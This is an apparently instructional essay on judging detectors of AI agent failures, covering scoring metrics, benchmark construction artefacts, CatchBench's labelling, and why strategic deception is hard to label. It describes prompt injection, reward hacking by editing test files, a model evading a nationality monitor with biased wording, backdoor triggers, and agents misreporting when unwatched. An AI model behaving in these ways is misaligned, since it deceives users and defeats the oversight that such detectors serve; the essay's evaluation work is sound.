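# Telling a detector's reasoning from artefacts of how its benchmark was built

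## What a detector's score can and cannot show

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools to search the web, run code, read mail or edit files, choosing each next step based on the results. A trace is the step-by-step record of a run, with its messages, tool calls and tool results. Agents produce traces faster than people can read them, so developers use other programs, called detectors, to pick out the runs in which something went wrong. A detector may be a three-line rule, a classifier trained on examples, a probe (a small classifier that works on a model's internal activations), or a second language model instructed to judge the agent. Each takes a trace and outputs a verdict or a numerical score.

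Benchmarks differ in what they count as an agent going wrong. *AgentDrift* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) provides 12,536 synthetic traces for detectors of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as an e-mail, so that the agent starts working for the attacker. *hacktrace* (2026) covers reward hacking in code generation, where an agent gets its program past the tests without solving the problem, for instance by tampering with the test file. A detector can also work before the agent has done anything. One task in *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) is to flag capabilities in an agent's declared configuration that its job does not need.

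Scoring a detector takes a benchmark, a set of cases each labelled positive (something went wrong) or benign. The process that assigns those labels can be poor. Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026), in *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, gave agents arithmetic problems and a calculator that sometimes returned wrong values, then audited the rules that labelled the traces. One rule counted any repeated calculator call as the agent checking its work. It agreed with a human reviewer on 67 of 81 traces (82.7%). A rule that always answered "no verification" would have agreed on 92.6%, because the reviewer gave that label to 75 of the 81. Cohen's kappa between the actual rule and the reviewer, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was only 0.29. In 12 of the 14 disagreements, the rule counted a repeated call that was not a check, for instance when a model was stuck in a loop. The reviewer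 had chosen the traces and could see the automatic labels, but two annotators who worked blind on a random sample agreed with the rule no better.

### How the scores work

Each verdict is one of four types. A true positive (TP) is a bad case that the detector flags, a false negative (FN) is a bad case that it misses, a false positive (FP) is a benign case that it flags, and a true negative (TN) is a benign case that it lets pass. The usual measures are ratios of these counts. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) gives an example with 20 cases, once with equal numbers of positives and negatives and once with fewer positives than negatives.

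| Measure | Definition | 10 positive, 10 benign | 5 positive, 15 benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, or true-positive rate | TP / (TP + FN) | 6/10 = 0.60 | 3/5 = 0.60 |
| False-positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 4/10 = 0.40 | 6/15 = 0.40 |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 6/10 = 0.60 | 3/9 = 0.33 |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 0.60 | 0.43 |

Recall is the share of bad cases that the detector finds, and precision is the share of its alarms that are right. F1 is their harmonic mean, which is low if either is low. The detector in the right-hand column is as good as the one on the left; it catches the same share of bad cases and raises false alarms on the same share of benign ones. The columns differ only in their mix of bad and benign cases. If one case in a hundred were bad, the same detector's precision would be about 1.5%, so precision on a benchmark where half the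 cases are bad poorly predicts precision where bad cases are rare.

An F1 score also means little unless it is compared with a floor, the F1 of a policy that flags every case. Such a policy has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the share of positives, *p*, so its F1 is 2*p*/(1 + *p*). When half the cases are positive, the floor is 0.67, which is higher than the 0.60 scored by the detector in the left-hand column. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) proved in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* that a classifier with no information maximises F1 by flagging every case. On the configuration task in CatchBench, the floor is 0.601 and the best entrant scores 0.695.

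Two detectors can have similar F1 scores but make very different errors. The baseline in AgentDrift, a logistic regression on surface features, finds 55.4% of attacks and has an F1 of 0.647, which implies a precision of about 0.78. It misses almost half of the attacks, but nearly four in five of its alarms are correct. Attacks make up 44% of the corpus, so if the test set keeps that proportion, a detector that flagged everything would catch every attack, raise a false alarm on every benign example, and still have an F1 of about 0.61.

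Many detectors output a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which it counts as an alarm. ROC-AUC evaluates the scores without requiring that choice. The ROC curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves, and the area under it equals the probability that a randomly drawn positive case scores higher than a randomly drawn benign one (a tie counts as half). Suppose two positive cases score 0.9 and 0.4 and three benign cases score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The positive case scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the ROC-AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0, whatever the share of positives.

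ROC-AUC averages over all thresholds, including ones nobody would use, such as one that raises an alarm on 40% of benign runs. For a detector that has to run all day, the true-positive rate at a fixed false-positive rate is more useful. For example, if the threshold is set so that exactly 10 of 1,000 benign traces exceed it, and 46 of 50 bad traces also exceed it, the true-positive rate is 0.92 at a 1% false-positive rate. With only 100 benign traces, a single trace would determine that threshold. In *hacktrace*, the offline version of the detector recalls 98% of the reward hacks at 1% false positives. A rival method, MultiMax, recalls 92% overall but 71% on the part of the data where the agent could edit the tests.

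A recall figure is nearly useless without the false-positive rate. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), a study of detectors for malicious prompts, tested one language-model judge with four wordings of its instructions. Depending on the wording, the judge caught as few as 11% of indirect injections, with a 1.4% false-positive rate, or as many as 93%, with an 18.9% false-positive rate. A commercial-style text classifier in the same study caught 99.8% of them but also flagged 82.4% of the benign prompts.

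### Two detectors, one score

All of these measures depend only on the detector's outputs and the labels, not on how the detector arrived at those outputs.

Suppose a team builds a benchmark of 200 test cases. It labels 100 real traces benign and leaves them unchanged, then uses a script to plant an error in another 100. The script also happens to round every timestamp to the whole second when it saves the file. The rounding is a construction artefact, a feature that predicts the label only because of how the team made the cases. A detector could therefore tell the two groups apart either by finding the planted error or by looking at the timestamps.

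| Case | In the benchmark? | Detector that finds the error | Detector that looks at the timestamps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error, rounded timestamps | 100 cases | flags | flags |
| No error, ordinary timestamps | 100 cases | passes | passes |
| Error, ordinary timestamps | none | flags | passes |
| No error, rounded timestamps | none | passes | flags |

Both detectors score exactly 1 on precision, recall, F1 and ROC-AUC. They differ only on cases that the benchmark does not contain. Statisticians call a quantity unidentified when two different values of it would produce the same data, and here the unidentified quantity is what the buyer of the detector wants to know. Ten thousand more cases from the same script would narrow the interval around the score, but the score still would not distinguish the two detectors.

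Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) give a toy example in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, using pictures of stars and moons. The stars are always at the top right or bottom left, the moons are always at the top left or bottom right, and the moons are smaller. A program could sort the pictures by shape, by number of white pixels or by location, and test pictures arranged the same way cannot show which rule it uses. When they moved the shapes, the accuracy of the network they had trained fell to chance, which showed that it had been using location. They define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on test data drawn the same way as the training data but fails on data that differ. One real example they give is a classifier for pneumonia in chest X-rays, which did well on scans from the hospitals in its training data but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had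 learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and to use that hospital's pneumonia rate in its predictions.

Real artefacts seldom match the label perfectly, which makes a score harder to interpret. If the rounded timestamps matched the label in 90% of cases, a detector that used nothing else would be 90% accurate, but so might one that looks for the errors themselves and misses some. A trained classifier can also use both kinds of evidence at once, and its score does not show how much it relies on each.

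A capable detector may not use the evidence of a fault, even when that evidence is in the trace. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes models trained several times on the same data, with only arbitrary settings such as the random seed changed. The copies had equivalent scores on held-out data but behaved differently in tests designed to probe them. Training may therefore miss a good solution and return another one, because both can score equally well. For trained detectors, this also means that when one copy passes such tests, it does not automatically mean that another will.

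Artefacts get into a benchmark in two main ways, which *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) describes in causal terms. The first is confounding, where a common cause affects both the label and an irrelevant feature. If a builder takes the faulty runs from one model and the benign runs from another, each model's phrasing will predict the label. The second is selection, where the rule for admitting a case depends on both the label and the feature. If a builder throws out every faulty run in which the agent apologised, an apology will predict the benign label.

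### A testable meaning for "reasoning"

People who publish detectors often want to claim that theirs reasons about behaviour. That claim can be tested under a working definition in which a detector reasons about behaviour if its verdict changes when the behaviour that decides the label changes, and stays the same when irrelevant features of the case change.

In the timestamp example, one test is to repair the planted error but leave the timestamps rounded, which should change the verdict from bad to benign. Another is to round the timestamps of a clean trace, which should leave the verdict unchanged. Both tests are necessary because a detector that passes everything never changes its verdict after an irrelevant edit, and one that raises an alarm at any edit always responds to relevant ones.

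Veitch and colleagues state the stability requirement exactly. Let *Z* be the information that should not influence the prediction, and *X*(*z*) the case as it would have been if *Z* were *z*, with all else fixed. A predictor *f* is counterfactually invariant to *Z* if *f*(*X*(*z*)) = *f*(*X*(*z′*)) for all values *z* and *z′* (strictly, for almost all cases). They also show why an ordinary test set is not enough to verify this property, since it contains only one version of each case. Ordinary data can show statistical patterns that an invariant predictor must produce, but other predictors can produce them too, so checking invariance itself requires making the other version.

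Deciding which features are irrelevant also requires a judgement about the task. For example, an agent stuck in a loop produces a long trace, so trace length is partly a consequence of the fault and gives a detector some real evidence of it. But in a corpus where failed runs are short because of how the builders collected them, length is an artefact.

This definition of reasoning doesn't require inner thought, so a three-line rule that passed both kinds of edit would qualify. If a language-model judge passed them, that would not show whether it understood anything or whether the explanation it printed affected its verdict. Limiting the definition in this way is consistent with the advice of Geirhos and colleagues, who adapt an old maxim of animal psychology to warn against crediting a system with a high-level ability when a shortcut explains the result just as well.

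The test also assumes that people can say which behaviour decides the label. That was doubtful for "verification" in the traces of Adeniji and colleagues, where the two blind annotators agreed with each other no better than with the automatic rule, again with a kappa of 0.29. When human judges differ that much, there is no settled behaviour for an edit to change, and a detector can fail the test without being flawed.

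### The precedent of 2018

The best-known demonstration of the problem comes from natural language inference, in which a program has to say whether a second sentence, the hypothesis, follows from a first, the premise (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). For the large Stanford corpus SNLI, crowd workers were shown a premise and wrote three hypotheses, one for each label. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained fastText, a simple text classifier that works from single words and word pairs, on the hypotheses alone. Without the premises, the classifier should have done about as well as always guessing the most common label, which is right 34.3% of the time, but it was right 67.0% of the time. On the two test sets of MultiNLI, a later and more varied corpus, it reached 53.9% and 52.3%, compared with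 about 35% for always guessing the most common label.

The clues came from the habits of people writing quickly. Workers often contradicted a sentence by using "nobody" or "never", or by saying that someone was asleep. They wrote sentences that followed from the premise by making it less specific, such as by changing "dog" to "animal". Neutral sentences tended to be long because workers added a purpose or a cause. The example in the workers' instructions did several of these things and may have primed them.

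Gururangan and colleagues then split the test items into those that the blind classifier got right ("easy") and those it got wrong ("hard"), and ran three leading models at the time on both. The best model scored 86.5% on all of SNLI, 93.4% on the easy items and 72.7% on the hard ones. The drop is large, but the hard items are by construction those where the surface clues mislead or run out, so they may be difficult for other reasons as well. A score of 72.7% is also still far above guessing, so the models had learned something about inference, though less than the overall score suggested. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018), published the same year, set out the principle that a system can be said to understand the relation between two sentences only if its answer depends on both.

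These examples are old and their models are tiny by present standards, but the fault persisted when language models replaced crowd workers as the writers. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, gave GPT-4, Llama-2 and Mistral essentially the same instructions that the SNLI workers had received. Classifiers that saw only the hypothesis were 86% to 96% accurate on the machine-written items, against 72% on the human-written ones. Ten well-chosen words were enough to exceed 60% accuracy. GPT-4 wrote "swimming in a pool" over 10,000 times. They deliberately studied raw output, which a careful benchmark builder would filter, but the direction of the result is worrying for agent benchmarks, many of which consist of text that a model was instructed to write.

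Researchers have begun to report the same fault in agent records. In CatchBench, a rule based only on the order in which a configuration lists its capabilities scores a perfect F1 on one of six sources, each a set of cases from one procedure. Pinjari and Saint-Germain measured and reported repeated templates and leaking identities in their own corpus, whose traces all come from a single model.

### The order of work

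The order of the checks depends on how much effort each one takes and what it needs from the others. The first is provenance, a record of how the builders made and labelled each case. Without this record, nobody would think to look at the timestamps. Next come blind baselines, which are rules or models given only the artefacts of construction and not the behaviour itself. If one of them scores well, the artefacts reveal the labels, however good the detector may be. Size controls then measure how much of the score could come from trace length and similar by-products of a run alone.

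The later checks need new data. Keeping one whole source out of building and tuning the detector shows whether the score holds up on data made by a different procedure. Hard cases, such as benign runs built to resemble bad ones, remove the easy contrasts but can introduce new artefacts. Editing the evidence tests the working definition of reasoning directly. This check comes late because someone has to confirm, for each edited trace, whether the label changed, which is laborious. The last step is to report results separately for each source, with their uncertainty, because a pooled average can hide a leak that an earlier check found.

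## Record how each test case was made and labelled

Each test case has a provenance record with five fields. The source field records the procedure and the exact version of any file involved. The selection rule field gives the criterion the builder used to keep some candidates and discard others. The generator field identifies what produced the content, which may be an agent working on a task, a person, a script, or a language model with a particular prompt. The ordering field describes the order of items within a case and of cases within the file. The label process field describes the procedure that made the case positive or benign.

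A completed record can expose an artefact before anyone runs a detector. In the CatchBench configuration task, Zhao and colleagues label each unneeded tool, or capability, "excess". They drew on InjecAgent, a 2024 benchmark of prompt-injection attacks, for 340 of the configurations. InjecAgent pairs a tool the user needs with tools the attacker wants the agent to call. Their appendix gives enough detail to write out the record.

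| Field | Entry for the InjecAgent configurations |
|---|---|
| Source | Four files of test cases from InjecAgent |
| Selection rule | Skip cases where the user's tool is also an attacker's tool, drop duplicate lists, keep at most 20 per user tool, take attack types in turn |
| Generator | A script that joins the user's tool and the attacker's tools into one list |
| Ordering | User's tool first, attacker's tools after it |
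| Label process | User's tool is needed, attacker's tools are excess |

The last two rows contain the same information, so a capability's position reveals its label in all 340 configurations. Zhao and colleagues shuffled the order of the capabilities in another part of the corpus, which removes that clue.

The version matters because public datasets change. Who&When Pro, a large collection of agent traces with planted errors, has 12,326 traces according to its paper. When Zhao and colleagues checked in August 2026, the copy linked from the project's site had 10,784 rows and 17 kinds of error, and a second copy was listed as having more than 13,500 traces and 18 kinds. Two detectors reported as tested on Who&When Pro may therefore have been run on different cases. Zhao and colleagues recorded the exact version of each of the three trace collections they did use, and their scoring program stops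 if the public copy no longer matches that version.

Cases with a common origin also need a common identifier. The 660 customer-service runs that CatchBench takes from a benchmark called tau-bench are attempts by four models at the same 165 tasks. Treating them as 660 independent cases would overstate how precisely they measure a detector's performance. Zhao and colleagues left out Who&When Pro partly because its documentation had no identifier showing which planted errors started from the same original run.

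### The marks that each route leaves

Builders get their cases by five main routes, often in combination, and each tends to leave its own kind of mark.

| Route | Usual basis of the label | Mark it tends to leave | What to record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collected traces | Outcome of the run, or human review | Bad and benign runs differ in task, model or length | Selection rule, task and model for each run |
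| Behaviour elicited by a prompt | The instruction given, or a comparison with a run that lacked it | Wording of the prompt, theatrical style in the reply | The whole prompt |
| Generated text | The label requested from the writing model | Stock phrases, repeated templates | Model, prompt and template |
| Planted faults | The place of the edit | A broken regularity that holds in every untouched record | Editing script and original record |
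| Assembled tool lists | The pool each tool came from | Order of the list, naming habits of each pool | Ordering and origin of each tool |

The choice of which collected traces to keep can reveal their labels, even though nobody wrote the traces with a label in mind. CatchBench includes runs from SWE-Gym, an environment for training coding agents. The public file held 491 successes and 5,564 failures. Zhao and colleagues picked the batch that allowed the largest balanced sample, kept all 188 of its successes, and took the first 188 of its 2,241 failures. If the file listed runs by project, those failures would come from fewer projects than the successes, and the project's name would help to predict the label. The selection also lowered the failure rate from 92% in the file to 50%.

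A selection rule may also depend on a detail as trivial as the name of a field. For the task of finding the step where a run went wrong, CatchBench uses traces from Who&When, the smaller predecessor of Who&When Pro. The loading program keeps only files in which a field named "is_correct" is false. This selects all 126 files in the Algorithm-Generated part of the dataset and none of the 58 in the Hand-Crafted part, where the field is named "is_corrected". Zhao and colleagues excluded the Hand-Crafted part on purpose, because its runs have a median of 32 steps, compared with 10 in the Algorithm-Generated part. Without their note, a reader could not tell from the 126 failures that the longer runs were missing.

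When a builder elicits bad behaviour, whatever they used to elicit it usually stays in the trace. For example, some researchers train a model to misbehave only when it reads a certain trigger phrase. If every positive case contains the phrase and no benign case does, a detector can tell the two apart by the phrase alone. Generated text also tends to contain stock wording like that in the language-inference corpora.

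Planted faults can leave a mark that no reader of the trace would notice. Zhao and colleagues planted errors in successful coding runs by changing the links that show which earlier step each step relied on. Their software had drawn every link by one rule, joining each use of a file to the use immediately before it. Redirecting or deleting a link breaks that rule, and no clean run breaks it, so a program can find the edited step by checking the rule, without analysing what makes the error harmful.

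### The CatchBench configuration corpus

Most published benchmarks describe one way of making test cases and one process for labelling them. The configuration corpus in CatchBench combines six sources and four label processes, and tags every record with its source and label process. Its 1,187 configurations declare 6,734 capabilities in total.

| Source | Configurations | Capabilities (share excess) | Configurations with any excess | Label process |
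|---|---|---|---|---|
| crewai: agent roles from 105 public code repositories | 298 | 598 (24.1%) | 90 | Two model judges agree |
| n8n: published workflow templates | 219 | 550 (8.4%) | 36 | Two model judges agree |
| mcp: public servers that offer tools to agents | 144 | 3,002 (48.5%) | 94 | Two model judges agree |
| injecagent: prompt-injection test cases | 340 | 850 (60.0%) | 340 | Tool's role in the original test |
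| sweagent: runs of a coding agent | 130 | 1,554 (40.2%) | 130 | Declared tools minus tools used |
| synthetic: cases the builders wrote | 56 | 180 (61.7%) | 56 | Builders added the excess |
| Total | 1,187 | 6,734 (43.0%) | 746 | Four processes |

"Excess" means something different under each process. In sweagent, a tool is excess if the agent did not use it in one recorded run. Zhao and colleagues call this a proxy, since an agent that fixed one bug without the search tool may well need it for the next. A language-model judge scores an F1 of 0.467 on this source, below the 0.574 for flagging everything. The score alone can't show whether the judge is bad at assessing coding tools or was marked wrong because its instructions ask whether the job needs the tool, while the label records whether a particular run used it.

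The imbalance in the fourth column could mislead anyone who reuses the corpus. Every configuration in injecagent, sweagent and synthetic has at least one excess capability, so all 441 clean configurations come from the three sources that the model judges labelled. CatchBench scores individual capabilities, and its published results do not depend on this imbalance. But if someone asked a detector whether a whole configuration was over-privileged, it could answer correctly in 526 of the 1,187 cases just by recognising the source.

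Selection rules also shaped the sources. The mcp source includes only servers that returned their list of tools without a login, so it omits those that require one, which may have more sensitive tools. The sources also differ greatly in the number of capabilities per configuration. The mcp servers make up 12% of the configurations but 45% of the capabilities, and a single server declares 622, which distorts any pooled score.

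In the released records, Zhao and colleagues replaced the public description of each agent's task with a short list of words, because some descriptions included their authors' contact details. Those words alone are not enough to check a label, but each record also gives the original's repository, version and file path, so a reader who doubts a label can usually go back to the material that the judges read.

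### When a detector helped to make the labels

In crewai, n8n and mcp, two language models from different vendors classified every capability, and a capability counted as excess only if both labelled it unneeded. This rule gives either model an advantage if it is later tested on the benchmark as a detector.

Suppose judges A and B each assess 100 capabilities. A calls 30 of them unneeded and B calls 24 unneeded. The 20 on both lists become the positives. Both judges flagged all 20, so each has no false negatives and a recall of 1. The ten capabilities that only A flagged count as its false positives, which gives it a precision of 20/30, or 0.67. B's precision is 20/24, or 0.83.

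With recall fixed at 1, F1 is 2*P*/(1 + *P*), as it was for flagging everything, but *P* is now the judge's precision. For a label maker, that is only the share of its flags that the other judge also raised. A's F1 is 0.80 and B's is 0.91. The calculation doesn't depend on whether the 20 capabilities really are unneeded. A could choose its 30 at random and still have a recall of 1. Because both judges have the same 20 true positives, the one that flags fewer capabilities always gets the higher score.

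Other ways of turning judges' votes into labels also fix some of the judges' scores in advance. If a capability counted as excess when either judge flagged it, each judge would have a precision of 1 by construction. If the labels came from one judge alone, that judge would have a perfect F1.

Zhao and colleagues measured the advantage by comparing the two label makers with Llama-3.3-70B, which had made none of the labels. On the same 656 configurations, the label makers scored 0.824 and 0.955, and Llama scored 0.703. Solving the formula for *P* gives precisions of about 0.70 and 0.91 for the label makers, so the other judge agreed with about nine in ten flags from the model that scored 0.955. The label makers may also be better judges than Llama, but these figures cannot show it.

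The judges labelled 661 configurations, but the comparison covers only 656 because of a separate fault. Llama's answer had to match the declared name of each capability exactly, and in five configurations it did not, for instance because the declared name contained a double space. An earlier version of the scoring program discarded the whole answer in such cases and counted Llama as having flagged nothing. One of the five was the server with 622 capabilities, 337 of them excess. Treating the five as abstentions raised Llama's F1 on the whole corpus from 0.659 to 0.695, which moved it from level with the rule-based scanners to ahead of them.

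A provenance record should list each model that voted on a label and how it voted. Anyone scoring a detector can then check whether the model it uses also helped label the test cases.

### How far the labellers agree

Cohen's kappa is (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ), where *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which two judges agree and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

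In the example with 100 capabilities, A and B both flag 20 and both pass 66, so *p*ₒ is 0.86. If A flagged 30% and B flagged 24% at random, they would both flag 0.30 × 0.24 of the capabilities and both pass 0.70 × 0.76 of them, so *p*ₑ is 0.604. Kappa is then 0.256/0.396, or 0.65.

The table gives the agreement that Zhao and colleagues report for the three sources with model judges. The chance agreement and the number of disputed capabilities are calculated from their figures.

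| Source | Agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa | Both judges say excess | Judges disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| crewai | 0.753 | 0.51 | 0.492 | 144 | about 148 |
| n8n | 0.880 | 0.75 | 0.515 | 46 | about 66 |
| mcp | 0.838 | 0.50 | 0.674 | 1,457 | about 486 |

The judges agree most often on n8n, but most of that agreement would arise by chance, because both label nearly everything in it as needed. The annotators of AgentProcessBench, a benchmark that labels each step of an agent's run, had 89.1% agreement. That could likewise be excellent or mediocre, depending on how common each label is.

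The last column shows a drawback of requiring both votes. A disputed capability counts as needed, and in crewai and n8n the disputed capabilities slightly outnumber those agreed to be excess. If a detector flags a disputed capability, that counts as a false positive, even though one of the two label makers also judged it excess. The rule therefore makes the positives more trustworthy but the benign cases less so. If the record keeps both votes, a scorer can leave out the disputed capabilities and check whether the ranking of detectors changes.

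Human labels need the same scrutiny. Zhao and colleagues list the kinds of evidence behind the labels in twelve other benchmarks of agent failures. People helped label ten of them, and in five of those they were the only labellers. The other two relied entirely on programs or on how the cases were built. Human annotators can still disagree, as those who labelled the arithmetic traces did. Zhao and colleagues say that people still need to check a sample of the crewai and n8n labels, with agreement reported.

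### Agreement between models is not independence

A high kappa would show that two judges apply the same standard, but that standard could be wrong. Language models learn from overlapping text, and Zhao and colleagues warn that even judges from different vendors may agree because of shared preferences. Experiments in 2026 give some idea of how strong such preferences are, though they tested models grading answers rather than labelling cases for a detector benchmark.

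In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical question answering, every model judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Differences in quality cannot explain this, because the judges were ranking the same answer. The bias appeared even in a Qwen model whose answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgements. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found that all its judges, which handle images as well as text, favoured their own output. Among models built on Qwen, the judge also favoured the other model's output in nine of the twelve pairings.

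The evidence that judges favour their own model family is weaker than the evidence that they favour themselves. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* found that judges favoured their family about as much as themselves, but its family figure includes the judge's own answers. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) avoids that problem by never letting a judge score its own output. It also cites earlier work in which judges favoured models that functioned like them, and warns against mistaking a family's better answers for bias.

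One experiment, whose task looks more like labelling, suggests the opposite. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), ten models assessed sets of story constraints that models had selected from a common pool, so there was no prose style for a judge to prefer. When judges were not told which model had made a selection, they scored their own selections slightly lower, even after controls for quality and severity. Telling a judge that a selection was its own raised the score, whether or not that was true, and attributing it to another model lowered the score.

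Deciding which tools a job needs also means choosing from a fixed list, so a bias toward familiar prose probably explains little of the label makers' lead in CatchBench. The voting rule explains part of that lead even without such a bias. The results on prose are more relevant when a detector reads long traces, because the agent's own writing is then part of the evidence. A Qwen judge may be too lenient with a Qwen agent, and a second Qwen judge used as a labeller may make the same mistake. The record should therefore name the model behind the agent as well as the models behind the labels.

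### Why deception is harder to label

A labeller can tell whether an agent needs a tool by studying the job, but to tell whether it deceived someone, they have to know what it believed and what it was trying to achieve, and a trace contains neither. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that this is the main obstacle to progress on deception detectors. They focus on strategic deception, which they define as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone to bring about some outcome. In their view, researchers lack examples of it that they can label confidently, so they cannot test whether any detector finds it. All three work at Google DeepMind, and most of their experiments use Google's models.

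Smith and colleagues begin with a distinction from the study of animals. A stick insect misleads predators by its shape, and an opossum plays dead by instinct. A poker player bluffs because of what the bluff will make an opponent think. Only the poker player's deception is strategic, but a single observation may not be enough to tell strategic deception from a habit. Their example is a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then runs out to play. If it keeps whining when the owner is plainly sceptical, it has probably just learned that whining gets the door opened.

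Smith and colleagues give the example of a model that other researchers trained to summarise loan applications. The training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which the monitor didn't catch. It may have planned to conceal its reasons, or it may have acquired a reflex for writing harshly about some people. Smith and colleagues think a reflex is more likely after such narrow training, but they would want experiments before labelling the case either way.

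Role-play creates a second ambiguity. In one scenario from MASK, a 2025 honesty benchmark, the model plays a secret-service agent guarding classified documents after a security incident, and the President asks whether everything is safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered that it was, in a reply full of stage directions about its rigid posture and unwavering gaze. MASK would label the reply dishonest because it contradicts a fact in the prompt, but the model may have been acting out a part without intending to deceive anyone.

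To test whether models take such scenarios seriously, Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether each prompt was likely to occur in real use. All except the smaller Gemma model judged most groups of MASK prompts much less plausible than a control set of real prompts. When asked to guess the prompt writer's job, Gemini often named AI safety or machine-learning research for MASK prompts but seldom for the real ones. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the questions themselves may have prompted the suspicion, so the results do not establish how the model interpreted the scenario when responding to the original prompt.

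An early version of another dataset paired a multiple-choice question about viruses with a statement that a correct answer would help the user build a biological weapon. The model had to reply with a single letter, and a wrong answer to a question it could normally answer counted as deceptive. Gemma often gave the wrong letter and then explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan. A model trying to fool someone would be unlikely to add that explanation, although Smith and colleagues allow that Gemma may have tried to deceive the user and failed to conceal it.

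The third problem is that a prompt can change what a model believes. Many label rules count a statement as a lie if it contradicts a belief the model showed in another conversation. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, a model from another company. Gemini then called itself Qwen, even after they told it that it could stop role-playing. The same remark almost always made it drop the characters from MASK. They conclude that Gemini may have adopted the new identity, in which case "I am Qwen" was an honest mistake. They considered whether it was just obeying its instructions, but found that telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same lasting effect. This doesn't settle the question, because permission to stop role-playing fits a prompt that mentioned pretending better than one that did not.

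Even when the facts are all in the prompt, labels can be unreliable. In one MASK case, a church's staff know about a rodent infestation, and a visitor asks about it. The model admits to a pest problem but invents reassuring details. MASK checks only whether the model denied that the staff knew, so the reply is labelled honest. A language-model judge that read the whole exchange classified it as a lie, and Smith and colleagues often agreed with the judge when its verdict differed from MASK's label. They point out that treating its verdicts as the truth would bring back circularity, because the judge would then score 100% by definition. They add that MASK exists mainly to compare how often different models lie, and that errors in single labels matter less for that purpose.

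#### Five workarounds and a game

Smith and colleagues consider five ways around these problems. One is to look for statements that the model believes to be false, regardless of its intent. Such cases are easier to produce, but a labeller still has to establish what the model believes and decide whether fiction counts. The approach also misses models that mislead by saying only true things. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), a survey of deception benchmarks, lists omission and misleading emphasis among the areas that still need their own benchmarks.

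A second way to label cases is to use the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. When a model writes that it intends to mislead the user, the label is seldom in doubt. However, this method creates an artefact, because every positive case then contains an open statement of intent, and any deception without one goes into the benign set. A detector that searches for such statements would score very well, and nobody could tell from the score whether it could detect deception without them.

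Builders can also train a model to hold a particular false belief, or to lie about a true one. They then have to check that the training worked, which raises the same questions about belief as before, and checking is harder if the model has learned to hide its belief. Another option is to study spontaneous behaviour in agents, which has the advantage that actions can contradict words. But each case then has more possible explanations, and present models may not deceive strategically in such settings at all. The last option is to hope that detectors built on simple lies will work on strategic ones. Smith and colleagues do not deny that this could happen, but nobody could demonstrate it without labelled strategic cases.

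They also suggest a design that doesn't need labels for individual cases. Two equally capable players compete at a game that rewards lying, and only one has access to the lie detector. If that player wins clearly more than half the games, the detector is useful. Artefacts can affect this design too. In the party game Werewolf, the players with the werewolf role have the most reason to lie, so a detector could succeed by identifying who has that role.

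The argument is strongest for short conversations, where a model's words are almost the only evidence. Many agent benchmarks are about acts instead. A labeller can check whether an agent edited the test file without working out what the agent believed. Smith and colleagues themselves consider reward hacking in complex tasks a promising area. But the difficulty returns if the builder labels the edit "deceptive", because that label implies a purpose that the edit alone does not establish.

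To support such a claim, *From Hallucination to Scheming* advises evaluators to vary the incentives and the oversight and compare the results. If an agent misreports its work only when it stands to gain and nobody is checking, strategy becomes a more plausible explanation than habit. Because the evidence for the label lies in the differences between runs, the record has to link each trace to the others in its set. The survey adds that a model able to tell a test from real use may not show strategic deception in the test. A builder who followed this advice could therefore still label such a model's runs benign.

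## Run baselines that cannot see the behaviour

A provenance record lists the features of a case that could reveal its label. A blind baseline, also called a construction-only baseline, predicts the label from one of these features alone to test whether that feature reveals it.

### The floor under every score

The simplest baseline flags every case. Its recall is 1 and its precision is the share of cases that are positive, *p*, so its F1 is 2*p*/(1 + *p*). If 60% of the cases are positive, its F1 is 1.20/1.60, or 0.75. At 10% it is 0.18, and at 90% it is 0.95.

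The table applies this to the six sources of agent configurations in CatchBench, where the positives are capabilities the agent's job does not need. The scores come from Zhao and colleagues, and the mcp row omits the server with 622 capabilities.

| Source | Share excess | Floor | Best entrant | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n8n | 0.08 | 0.154 | 0.528 | 0.374 |
| crewai | 0.24 | 0.388 | 0.518 | 0.130 |
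| sweagent | 0.40 | 0.574 | 0.574 | 0.000 |
| mcp | 0.47 | 0.640 | 0.744 | 0.104 |
| injecagent | 0.60 | 0.750 | 0.990 | 0.240 |
| synthetic | 0.62 | 0.763 | 0.972 | 0.209 |

The best result on n8n (0.528) is more than three times its floor, while the best on sweagent (0.574) is no better than flagging everything. Without the floors, the sweagent result would look like the better of the two.

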